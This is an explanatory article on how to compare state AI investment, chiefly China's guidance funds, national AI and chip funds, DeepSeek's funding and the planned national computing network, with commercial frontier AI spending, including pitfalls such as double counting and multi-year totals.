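# State AI investment in China and other countries compared with commercial frontier AI spending

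## The kinds of AI spending and how they can be compared

State AI investment is the money that governments, and the funds, banks and companies they control, put into artificial intelligence. China, the United States, the Gulf monarchies and many European countries all have such programmes. China's attract the most attention because they are large and outsiders find them hard to understand. A few companies, most of them American, pay for most of the work on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Private owners also hold more AI supercomputers than governments do, according to a survey of 500 by the research institute Epoch AI, reported in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center*.

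Figures for state and commercial AI spending are easy to find but hard to compare. A Chinese state bank's five-year lending plan and an American company's quarterly computing bill are both called "AI spending", even though the company has already incurred its bill and the bank may never lend the full amount.

### What the money buys

A developer trains a frontier model with software that processes an enormous amount of text, code and images. The software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Training requires AI chips, which are processors designed for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 calculations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. The same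 kinds of chips then run the finished model for users, which is called inference. The processing capacity used for both training and inference is called compute, and it can be measured in chips or calculations. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference.

The large sums begin with the data centres that house the chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, published in May 2026, estimates that a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of capacity for its computers costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. (OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power about 1.5 million American homes.) Electricity costs roughly $0.6 billion a year at the price and load Epoch assumes, which is less than its prominence in public debate suggests.

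Epoch AI compares building costs with running costs by converting each up-front sum into a yearly cost. It multiplies the sum by a factor that depends on how long the asset lasts and the cost of capital. This factor is 0.24 for servers and network equipment and 0.13 for buildings. By this method, the data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year. Servers, the machines that hold the chips, make up 60% of that because they are expensive and go out of date within a few years. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

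Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends up front in a year on lasting assets such as data centres and chips. The owner of the asset records it, and the owner is often not the company that makes the model. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains. The cloud company records capex when it buys the chips, and the model developer records an expense when it rents them, so adding the two together counts the same chips twice.

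*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that research staff, including their shares in the company, accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing four models from GPT-3 (2020) to Gemini Ultra (2023). Hardware accounted for 47–64% and energy for 2–6%. Company accounts are more recent, but they cover the whole business rather than only model development. According to accounts tabulated by Epoch AI for two Chinese developers, compute made up about 57% of expenses at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and about 62% at Z.ai in the first half of that year. Compute was also about 57% of expenses at Anthropic, a company many times their size, in the third quarter of 2026.

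Even with good accounts, the cost of a model can be measured in several ways. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but attributed only $40 million to the final training run, because the chips kept most of their value and were then used for other work. Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that such runs took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. The exact shares are not very reliable, because the estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but the final runs were a minority of spending in every case. For a state that wants to build a frontier model from nothing, the most relevant figure is probably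 the purchase price of the hardware, unless it can rent or requisition someone else's.

### The channels of state-backed money

State-backed money comes from a government budget, or from a fund, bank or company that a government controls. How much of the published sum the state gives up depends on the channel.

Budget grants are the simplest kind of spending. A ministry or research council gives money to a university, laboratory or company, which does not have to repay it. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a study by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, estimates that China's central government spends several billion dollars a year on such research grants. Recorded Future has low confidence in this estimate because it could see the budgets of only some of the institutions involved.

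Guidance funds are investment funds that Chinese government bodies set up to draw other capital into industries the state favours. They buy stakes in companies to earn a return. Their advertised size usually includes money from partners, so it overstates what the government puts in. In March 2025, China's planning agency announced a national fund with a headline figure of about one trillion yuan. Official sources cited in China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) describe that figure as regional and private capital the fund is meant to attract.

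Loans from state banks account for some of the largest figures and are the easiest to misread. Borrowers have to repay them, so the amount lent overstates the subsidy. If a state bank lends 100 million yuan at two percentage points below the market rate, the subsidy is 2 million yuan a year plus any losses from default, but the headline figure will be 100 million. Banks also tend to report total loans outstanding, which build up over years, whereas a comparison needs one year's new lending.

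Capex by state-owned companies is actual spending on equipment, but industry totals often don't list it separately. China Banking News cites a forecast that Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the three big telecoms operators, among others, would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025. The telecoms operators are state-owned and the other three are private. Because the total combines them, readers can take it as evidence of state power or of private enterprise, depending on their assumptions.

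Military and intelligence agencies buy AI through contracts, and part of this spending is public. In the US federal budget for fiscal 2025, the Department of Defense and its research agency DARPA accounted for about $3.4 billion of the $11.2 billion that Recorded Future reports for research in AI and information technology. Outsiders can at best estimate bounds on classified budgets. If a contract pays for the use of a model that a company has already built, the agency gets the capability for far less than it cost to develop.

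Tax relief is not recorded as spending. Epoch AI sets sales tax at zero in its data-centre model because most American states exempt the equipment. Its other figures imply about $21 billion of servers per gigawatt, so an illustrative 6% sales tax would have raised nearly $1.3 billion per gigawatt. Lists of American AI programmes probably leave out this public contribution to private data centres.

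Sovereign wealth funds invest a state's savings, often from oil and gas, to earn a return. They can take stakes in AI companies anywhere, so the models and the people who know how to make them may be in another country. The same sum will also appear in the company's record of funds raised.

That last problem is widespread. Chinese guidance funds invest in start-ups that databases of private investment also cover, and Recorded Future warns that the private totals for China probably include state money. Total spending is therefore lower than the sum of the published figures for each channel, and nobody seems to know by how much.

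### Four errors that spoil comparisons

**Adding announced money to spent money mixes different stages of spending.** Announced money is a stated target, committed money is a legally pledged sum, and spent money is cash already paid. Anthropic, which has had to disclose its finances to sell shares, shows how much the amounts at these stages can differ. The New York Times counted agreements worth up to $807 billion, some of them conditional, after Anthropic's first public filing on 26 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) cites $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments from that amendment, and $9.9 billion in compute and infrastructure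 expenses for the quarter to September.

Both figures are correct, although the larger is ninety times the smaller. Anthropic must make many of the committed payments whether or not it uses the capacity, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) points out. A government's announced target is usually less binding because suppliers cannot sue to enforce it.

Comparing a multi-year total with a single year's spending makes the multi-year programme look too large. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government announces a $100 billion programme over ten years and a company spends $25 billion in one year. Comparing those two figures makes the state's spending look four times as large as the company's. But the state spends an average of $10 billion a year, so the company's annual spending is two and a half times as large. The first comparison overstates the state's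 relative spending by a factor of ten.

Dividing by the number of years is a large improvement but still rough, because spending tends to start low and climb. Anthropic expects about half of its commitments, $447.5 billion, to fall before December 2030, which averages a little over $100 billion a year. Only $70 billion falls due in the first twelve months, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). China Banking News's figure of nearly 130 billion yuan a year for Alibaba, averaged from a three-year plan of more than 380 billion, is also only a rough guide to spending in any one year. The choice of year matters too. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and at that pace a two-year-old figure is too low by a factor of nearly six.

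A fund labeled "AI" may also cover semiconductor plants, robotics, cloud services and any firm that uses machine learning, so its total may overstate spending on AI models. One study of Chinese guidance funds counted 9,623 AI firms among their investments, while a narrower database of private investment covers 2,100 Chinese AI companies. Recorded Future, which cites both, thinks the wider definition may lead to an overestimate. The American budget figure of $11.2 billion for AI and information technology also falls to $2.8 billion when it includes only the civilian items that the budget classes as "core" or "cross-cut" AI.

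Company capex, like the state figures, includes spending on things other than frontier AI. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta, for example, needs a great many chips to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. Comparing all Chinese "AI industry" money with frontier developers' budgets therefore overstates the state's relative spending, while comparing all Big Tech capex with government grants for models overstates the companies'. Spending on chip factories matters to AI because it may yield compute some years later, but it should be compared with what other countries and companies spend on chip factories.

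Converting at the market rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar can understate Chinese research spending, because a Chinese salary may pay for as much research as a much larger American one. Economists correct for this with purchasing-power rates, which compare what money buys in each country. The correction suits wages, land and construction, but not chips that trade at world prices.

Converting a budget that mixes hardware with other spending requires both the market exchange rate and a purchasing-power rate. Suppose a Chinese agency has the equivalent of $10 billion at the market rate and spends 60% of it on hardware at world prices, which is the servers' share in Epoch's data-centre model. If everything else costs half as much in China as in America, the agency gets $6 billion of hardware and its other $4 billion buys what $8 billion would buy in America, so the whole budget is worth $14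 billion. The market rate alone understates this at $10 billion, and a purchasing-power rate applied to everything overstates it at $20 billion. For chips, the market rate may overstate what the money buys. American export controls restrict what Chinese buyers can get, and Recorded Future reported in May 2025 that only about 40% of Huawei's Ascend chips worked when they came off the production line, which raises the cost of each working chip. Market rates therefore work tolerably well for comparing spending on compute but poorly for spending on researchers.

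### From spending to capability

Even when spending figures are comparable, low visible spending by a state may not mean that its AI capability is low. A state could hide part of its spending or obtain models that others have paid for, and some people argue that states may already have dangerous capabilities (abilities that could cause mass harm if misused) that no public release reveals. Denain and Wu give one reason to take this possibility seriously. If most frontier spending goes on finding out what works, a follower who learns the answer could repeat the result for a fraction of the cost. But a fraction of a frontier budget is still a large sum, and the follower also needs chips, electricity and skilled people.

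## China's state funds and what they put into AI companies

A Chinese ministry or city that wants to back an AI company often buys shares in it through a guidance fund instead of paying it a grant. According to a 2026 report by RAND, an American research institute, subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have levelled off or fallen since about 2022 as local budgets tightened, and the state now acts more as an investor. The funds' headline sizes are enormous, but the figures are much smaller after accounting for who contributed the money, over how many years, and which companies count as AI companies.

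### How a guidance fund works

A guidance fund is usually a limited partnership, in which one partner manages the money and the others mostly supply it. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical fund, in which a government agency acts as the managing partner, pays in money from taxes and land sales, and keeps a veto over investments. The other partners are frequently state-owned companies or state banks, although officials call the money they supply "social capital", a term that suggests private money.

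The fund can buy shares in a company directly, or it can put money into a second fund whose managers choose the companies. Beraja and colleagues found that 73% of the money went through these intermediate funds. Wang explains in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that national fund managers delegate to bring in people who know the industry and to attract more money from others.

In a hypothetical example, a city pays 4 billion yuan into a fund, and partners add 6 billion. The fund puts 2 billion into a second fund, which raises another 3 billion elsewhere. When the second fund buys 100 million yuan of shares in a start-up, 40 million comes from the first fund, including 16 million from the city's budget. The advertised sizes of the two funds add up to 15 billion yuan, but this counts the 2 billion transfer twice. Investors put in 13 billion in total, of which 4 billion came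 from the city.

The start-up issues new shares in exchange for the money and does not have to repay it as it would a loan. The fund recovers its money, if at all, by selling the shares, often after the company lists on a stock exchange, which can take years. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator and the finance ministry set up in 2017, led a 600-million-yuan investment in the speech-technology company Unisound in July 2018, and Unisound listed in Hong Kong in June 2025. The dates come from Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a reposted tally of AI deals by three state funds. The tally also shows that after nearly ten years the fund had received 30.1 billion yuan of its planned 100 billion in capital.

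### The $912 billion study

Most large estimates of Chinese state investment in AI companies are based on the work of Beraja and colleagues. They took lists of government funds from two commercial databases of Chinese venture capital and matched them to shareholder records in Tianyancha, a database of more than 80 million company registrations. When a government fund had invested in another fund, they traced that fund's holdings through up to four layers until they reached a company that made something. They linked more than 90% of the invested money to such companies. The final dataset has 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies, and the government funds had $912 billion by mid-2023.

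AI companies received 23% of the money the funds invested. Applying that share to the $912 billion gives about $210 billion, but the study puts the funds' investment in AI companies at $184 billion, the figure people usually quote. The most likely explanation is that the $912 billion and the 23% have different bases. Beraja and colleagues describe the $912 billion in their introduction as money the funds invested over a decade, but in their data section as the funds' total capital, which would include money raised but not yet invested. The 23% is a share of the amount invested. If $184 billion is 23% of that amount, the funds had invested about $800 billion, or 88% of their capital. Money that the researchers could not trace to a company may also account for some of the difference. The $184 billion is the safer figure because it counts recorded deals.

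The total covers 2000 to 2023, though the funds' AI investment grew steadily only from 2015. Even if nearly all of it was invested in the last ten years, the average for that decade was about $18 billion a year across all levels of Chinese government, including money from the funds' partners.

The definition of an AI company matters more than the gap between $184 billion and $210 billion. Beraja and colleagues classed a company as AI if the business description it filed at registration contained any of a list of keywords. The list includes "machine learning" and "neural networks", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". About 1.4 million companies matched. These descriptions cover what a company may do, so a firm that installs factory conveyors has good reason to include "automation", and would then be counted as an AI company.

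The industry ministry's own count is far smaller, at just over 6,600 Chinese AI companies at the end of June 2026, as Caixin reported in *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). Beraja and colleagues found 9,623 AI companies that had received government venture money, which is more than the ministry's total for AI companies of any sort. The dates differ and some of the firms will have closed, but the two counts clearly use very different definitions of an AI company. A widely read summary, Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, makes the reach of the money look wider by describing it as directed to the 1.4 million companies, though fewer than 1% of them received any.

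The $184 billion is a reasonable estimate of state-backed investment in Chinese companies that had something to do with data, software or automation. It is much too high as an estimate of spending on anything like a frontier model, though the size of the overestimate cannot be calculated from the data. The data end in 2023, only months after ChatGPT set off the race to build large language models, so most of the money went to an earlier generation of companies.

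The evidence on where the money went is stronger. Private venture funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. Government funds are spread about as widely as AI companies, and the provinces where they are over-represented are poorer ones. In those provinces, a larger share of the government money comes from a company's home city or province.

Government funds also pick weaker companies, at least by the study's measure, the number of software products a company had made before it received investment. Privately backed companies had made about three times as many. After investment, the government-backed companies grew faster. By the end of 2023, their software production had grown by about 500 percentage points more than that of unfunded companies of the same age and earlier output, compared with roughly 380 for privately backed companies. But a company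 with one product needs only five more to grow by 500%, and the privately backed companies stayed well ahead in absolute terms, with about 14 more products than similar unfunded companies, compared with about 6 more for the government-backed ones.

These results are evidence against the view that officials simply give money to friends and failing companies, but they don't show that the money caused the growth. Fund managers may have chosen companies that were about to grow anyway, and the two commercial databases over-represent prominent and successful deals, as Beraja and colleagues acknowledge. A count of software products also doesn't show whether anyone uses them.

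### The national funds, year by year

After the period covered by the study's data, Beijing set up three national funds that people often cite as evidence of a state AI effort on the American scale. Two of the funds are connected, and most of the money in the largest headline figure comes from investors other than Beijing.

The oldest of the three funds is the third phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or chip fund. The first phase had 138.7 billion yuan and the second, in 2019, had 204 billion. Wang puts the third, set up in 2024, at 344 billion. The earlier phases bought stakes in chip makers such as SMIC and in their equipment suppliers. Most of the money pays for factories and machinery.

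China's industry and finance ministries set up the national AI fund in January 2025, days after the US tightened controls on chip exports. The fund has a 13-year life and 60.06 billion yuan. According to Sina, 60 billion of that came from the third chip fund, the AI fund's only outside partner. Adding the two funds' totals together therefore counts that money twice.

The venture guidance fund's headline figure of one trillion yuan was a target for outside capital. The fund itself was 100 billion yuan when the planning agency and the finance ministry launched it, less than a year after the AI fund. It works through three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, with registered capital of 30 to 47 billion yuan each. Wang reports that these had signed more than 25 deals by August 2026, in AI, chips, quantum technology and biopharmaceuticals.

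Dividing each fund's size by its lifespan gives a rough yearly figure. Wang puts the nominal lifespan of such funds at 15 to 20 years, and the table uses that range for the chip fund and 20 years for the venture fund. Dollar figures use the September 2026 exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Fund | Size (yuan) | Life | Average per year | Stage of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | 60 billion | 13 years | 4.6 billion ($0.7 billion) | Committed |
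| Third chip fund | 344 billion, including the AI fund's 60 billion | 15–20 years | 17–23 billion ($2.6–3.4 billion) | Committed |
| Venture guidance fund, as launched | 100 billion | 20 years | 5 billion ($0.7 billion) | Committed |
| Venture guidance fund, headline | 1 trillion | 20 years | 50 billion ($7.5 billion) | Announced target |

Funds tend to buy in their first years and sell in their last, so the AI fund could well invest two or three times its annual average in a busy year. That would still be small by frontier standards, since its average annual investment is about 7% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

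### What the AI fund has bought

On 19 October 2026 Wei Wei, who heads the industry ministry's science and technology department, told a press conference in Beijing that the AI fund had invested in a batch of high-quality projects, but he did not name them or give a total. Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, counted three direct investments public by that date, all in leading developers of AI models. The fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek. It took part in a funding round that valued Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, at $35 billion. It also paid 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of Kling, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou. Kuaishou announced the Kling deal to the Hong Kong stock exchange, and TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) gives the same amount.

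Sina's tally, which combines company registrations with press reports, is longer and less certain. It lists about 16 investments, including small stakes in the speech-technology company iFlytek and the robot maker Deep Robotics, and a larger stake of about 9% in the security company Chaitin. The amounts Sina could find total about 5.4 billion yuan, or 9% of the fund after 21 months. Sina calls this slow, but it may only look slow because the total leaves out deals whose terms are unpublished. Even without those deals, the fund has invested about 3.1 billion yuan a year, two-thirds of the yearly average it needs over its life.

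The three investments Caixin lists do not fit Wang's description of the fund as aimed at early-stage companies. DeepSeek was worth 350 billion yuan after the fund invested, and the price of the Kling stake implies that business is worth more than 120 billion yuan. The fund's investments so far include small stakes, of about 1% or less, in the country's best-known AI developers. Private investors were already eager to buy shares in such companies, and stakes of this size make little difference to what the companies can afford.

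Yicai's *China's AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026) puts total funding for China's AI sector at more than 300 billion yuan in the first six months of 2026. The money traceable to the AI fund since January 2025 is less than 2% of that amount.

### City funds

Cities and provinces run most of China's guidance funds. Guangzhou, for example, launched a 20-billion-yuan AI fund on 14 April 2026. According to Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader*, the city government will supply at most 35% of the money, and the city and its districts together at most 40%. City and district budgets will therefore provide no more than 8 billion yuan, and other investors must provide at least 12 billion. The fund begins with three smaller funds of between 500 million and 3 billion yuan each, so the first phase will total between 1.5 billion and 9 billion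 yuan.

Guangzhou's state-owned companies also run more than 500 older funds. AI is a key investment area for nearly 200 of these, which have a combined size of over 160 billion yuan. The city's figure is more than two and a half times the size of the national AI fund, but it again uses a loose definition, since a fund with AI among its priorities can put most of its money elsewhere.

Local state funds usually attach local conditions to their investments. In March 2025 a state-backed industrial fund from Hangzhou joined a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan for Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), a well-known model developer based in Beijing. Zhipu said it would use the money partly to serve businesses in Hangzhou's province and the surrounding region, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*, which relays a Reuters report. Three months earlier,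 Zhipu had raised 3 billion yuan from investors that included a state-backed body in Beijing. City money was a substantial part of the budget for a developer of that size at the time, but it also obliged Zhipu to put effort into regional customers that it might otherwise have put into better models.

### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose cheap, capable models startled investors in early 2025, took no outside money until 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Its first funding round, which closed in June 2026, raised a little over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan, and most of the rest came from companies such as the internet group Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

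The terms of DeepSeek's funding round were unusual, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation*. Investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. They got no votes and cannot sell for five years. The national AI fund was the only exception, buying shares in DeepSeek itself, with voting rights. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* adds that the fund is exempt from the five-year lock-up and invested around $150 million.

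Most accounts of these terms rely on The Information and Reuters, and Reuters could not independently verify the details, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. Company registrations from July support the reported amounts. They give the AI fund about 0.28% of DeepSeek and the investors' partnership 8.52%, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). At Caixin's valuation of 350 billion yuan, the fund's stake is worth 980 million yuan, exactly its reported investment, and the partnership's is worth 29.8 billion. Adding Liang's 20 billion brings the total to 50.8 billion yuan. The registrations also show that the fund holds its shares directly while the other investors hold theirs through the partnership, but they don't show who has voting rights or who may sell.

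The state fund supplied about 2% of the money in DeepSeek's first round. Tencent put in roughly ten times as much but got no vote. CIW's newsletter article *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* concludes that companies dealing with DeepSeek are in effect dealing with Liang and Beijing.

This overstates the fund's voting power. A holder of 0.28% cannot block anything by its votes, and CIW itself puts Liang's control at roughly 84%. The direct stake more probably gives the fund a shareholder's access to information and a standing that no private investor has. The Chinese government hardly needs shares to influence DeepSeek, since it writes the laws the company works under and decides what the company may release or export. It had that power before it first bought shares in June 2026, so the purchase is weak evidence that who directs DeepSeek's research has changed. The purchase is also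 weak evidence of state funding, because DeepSeek would have raised 98% of the money without it.

The second round, in the autumn of 2026, was about twice as large. *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, puts it at about 100 billion yuan, after the company raised its target twice, first from 50 billion to 80 billion. CATL and Tencent were again among the biggest investors. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gives a total of nearly $16 billion and reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part.

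How much the state's role grew depends on the share of the round those institutions supplied. If they supplied a quarter, for example, they put in 25 billion yuan. That would be 25 times the AI fund's investment in June and more than four times the total AI fund investment that Sina could trace across all companies. State-backed money would then have become a significant part of DeepSeek's budget for chips and data centres. It would still be an investment at a market price in a company that many others wanted to buy into, and a state bank or insurer that buys shares before an expected stock-market listing may simply want the profit. The first round also suggests that the amount invested is not a reliable measure of control.

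### Waste, and whether the funds draw in private money

Much of the criticism of the funds comes from Chinese officials themselves. *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025) prescribes remedies for local governments that use funds to poach companies from their neighbours, for incompetent or timid managers, and for officials who interfere in individual investments. The official summary, Xinhua's *China to promote high-quality development of government investment funds* (2025), adds that funds should stop competing to back the same things and should avoid crowding out other capital. A year later, the planning agency and three ministries issued the first national framework on where the funds should invest and who should manage them. Zhu's *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* (2026) reports that the framework was meant to prevent waste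 and duplicated investment between regions. That Beijing acted again so soon suggests it did not think the first set of rules was enough.

Poaching is the clearest form of waste. If one city's fund persuades a robot maker to move from another city, both the fund and the company can report a success, but China has gained no new robot maker. Funds are also timid because officials answer for public money and want managers to avoid losses, whereas venture capital depends on a few large successes that pay for many failures. Guangzhou's AI fund has a minimum return of 4% a year, and a manager who has to meet that figure will be wary of a young company that plans to spend five years on research. Wang adds that funds that can in theory wait 15 or 20 years for results tend in practice to seek them much sooner, partly because of how national funds delegate decisions to regions and private firms.

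Before the present AI funds existed, researchers at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, reviewed hundreds of Chinese-language sources on China's state funds. They found that many funds were poorly conceived and poorly run, and that the model as a whole was often inefficient, but they also thought it had many advantages over older Chinese industrial policy. One difference is that a share in a company, unlike a subsidy, can be worth something to the state later.

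Wang also defends the funds against critics who point to inflated valuations and to the roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that have dissolved or deregistered in two years. Given the ministry's count of 6,600, most of these were probably AI companies only in the loosest sense. Wang replies that Beijing has built industries this way before. State capital also poured into solar panels and electric cars, and outsiders saw what looked like a bubble. On this view, producing a few successful companies involves many failures. The analogy is partly fair, but many factories can learn to make solar panels, and overcapacity makes the panels cheap. Training a frontier model takes a great many scarce chips in one place, which is harder to achieve when money is spread over hundreds of small companies in dozens of cities.

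Supporters' best evidence is that private investors follow the state. Beraja and colleagues found 4,115 AI companies with both government and private venture money, and the government invested first in about 71% of them. Among companies that had received government money before any private money, the average chance of later attracting a private fund was 53%. A direct investment by a government fund from the company's own area raised that chance by 21 percentage points, compared with an indirect investment by a fund from elsewhere. The effect was 23 points for companies that had produced little software and 14 points for those that had produced more.

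If only the money had mattered, an indirect investment should have helped about as much as a direct one. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors treat the government's choice of a company as information about its quality or its fit with coming policy. Investors may instead want the political protection that an official shareholder brings, and the researchers acknowledge that connections and corruption could play some part. The order of events doesn't prove much by itself, because government funds back companies at an earlier stage and would often come first even if private investors ignored them.

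State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the capital committed to Chinese private-equity funds in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to figures from the data provider Zerone that Chen (2026) cites in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. This rise suggests that the state funds have not drawn in private money on a large scale, which might have lowered the state's share or at least held it steady. Yue (2025), writing in Caixin Weekly, had already put government funds' share of the money in the market at more than 80%. With shares that high, some of the "private" funds in any study are probably investing state money too.

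Private investors had several reasons to leave, so the rise does not show that the state pushed them out. Foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 and about 20% in 2023, as tension with the United States grew and Washington prepared to restrict investment in Chinese AI. New rules in 2018 cut off the largest domestic source of private funding, and the crackdown on internet companies from 2021 frightened many of the remaining investors. State funds may have replaced private money that left partly because of Beijing's own policies.

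Zerone's figures also measure money that investors commit to funds, but much of the money that reaches the leading AI developers does not pass through such funds. For example, Liang, Tencent and CATL together supplied about two-thirds of DeepSeek's first round. This is consistent with RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), an analysis of China's industrial policy for AI, which concludes that private technology companies drive most of the growth in Chinese AI and that state support, some of it wasteful, has made them more competitive.

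## China's state-built computing network and military AI buying

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Chinese government had a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of linked data centres, more than 30 times the size of its national AI fund. State-owned companies would operate most of the sites.

### The 2-trillion-yuan plan

According to Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, is drafting the plan with other government bodies. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state-owned companies would run most of the data centres and connect them. The drafters want Chinese suppliers such as Huawei to provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, and want the sites to work as one network by 2028. Bloomberg's unnamed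 sources said the discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

Most of the money would come from central government borrowing and state funds for strategic industries, with the rest from bank loans and private capital. The borrowing would include ultra-long special bonds, which typically mature after more than ten years. A plan financed this way would put far more public money at risk than a guidance fund of the same advertised size, because private partners would supply a much smaller share. If the state funds include the chip fund, though, part of the sum is already counted in that fund's total.

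Bloomberg's sources also gave a larger figure of at least $735 billion, which includes power grid upgrades. About 60% of that is for electricity, which homes and factories will use too, so the total is a poor measure of AI spending. Neither figure includes what private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent spend on their own data centres.

The 80% target may be a smaller change than it looks. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* reports that Beijing had already barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres by November 2025, and had reportedly told sites less than 30% complete to remove any they had installed. Supply is the harder problem, because SMIC, which makes China's most advanced domestic chips, was running its best production line at more than 93% of capacity, and many chip designers were competing for that line's output.

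The day after Bloomberg's report, Trivium China, a firm that analyses Chinese policy, objected that the sum was not new. In *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), it points out that three Chinese agencies issued guidelines for data infrastructure in January 2025, and that officials said at the launch that the work would bring in roughly 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years.

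Trivium is right about the number, so Bloomberg's report is weak evidence that Beijing suddenly raised its ambitions. But the two figures may measure different things, because officials in 2025 were forecasting total investment from all sources, whereas Bloomberg describes a plan that the state would mostly finance and that excludes the big private companies. If both accounts are accurate, the state now intends to pay a larger share. The drafters may also have reused the old forecast, and Bloomberg's sources may have described it as a budget.

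On either reading, the average is 400 billion yuan a year, or about $60 billion. That is roughly 8% of the $725 billion that Bloomberg says leading American companies are setting aside for AI in 2026. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the five-year total of $295 billion would pay for just under 8 gigawatts of American data centres. It might buy more in China, where labour and construction cost less.

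The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) argues that the sum matters less than the coordination, since one government would direct debt, land, power and chips towards a single system. Coordination can speed up grid connections and land permits, but it does less to increase the supply of chips. It also depends on data centres being able to share work, and many that cities and provinces built could not.

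### What officials have said since

On 18 June, nine days after Bloomberg's report, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, while the government would coordinate and guide, according to China Net's *中国发布丨国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). A decisive role for market forces fits poorly with a plan financed mainly by government bonds.

On 31 July, another NDRC spokesperson, Jiang Yi, gave a larger figure, saying that China's computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030. According to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026), he also said that computing relies mainly on investment by enterprises. In China, "enterprises" includes state-owned companies such as China Mobile as well as private ones, so it is unclear from his remark how much of the money is state-backed.

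The Chinese wording is more cautious than the English headline. Liu (2026), in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, reports Jiang as saying that China plans to invest more than 5 trillion yuan in the power grid and about 5 trillion in underground pipes, both announced targets. For computing, he gave only a forecast of 4 trillion yuan, which he attributed to unnamed "relevant institutions".

In September the industry ministry published a five-year plan for the information and communications sector. The plan projects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Information infrastructure includes more than AI data centres, and the figure probably overlaps heavily with the NDRC's 4 trillion yuan, so adding the two would count a lot of money twice.

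The table converts each yuan figure at 6.7 to the dollar.

| Figure | Period | Average per year | Expected source of the money | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan, officials, January 2025 | Five years | 400 billion ($60 billion) | All investors | Forecast |
| 2 trillion yuan, Bloomberg, June 2026 | Five years | 400 billion ($60 billion) | Mainly government bonds and state funds | Draft plan, unconfirmed |
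| 4 trillion yuan, NDRC, July 2026 | 2026–2030 | 800 billion ($119 billion) | Mainly state-owned and private companies | Forecast |
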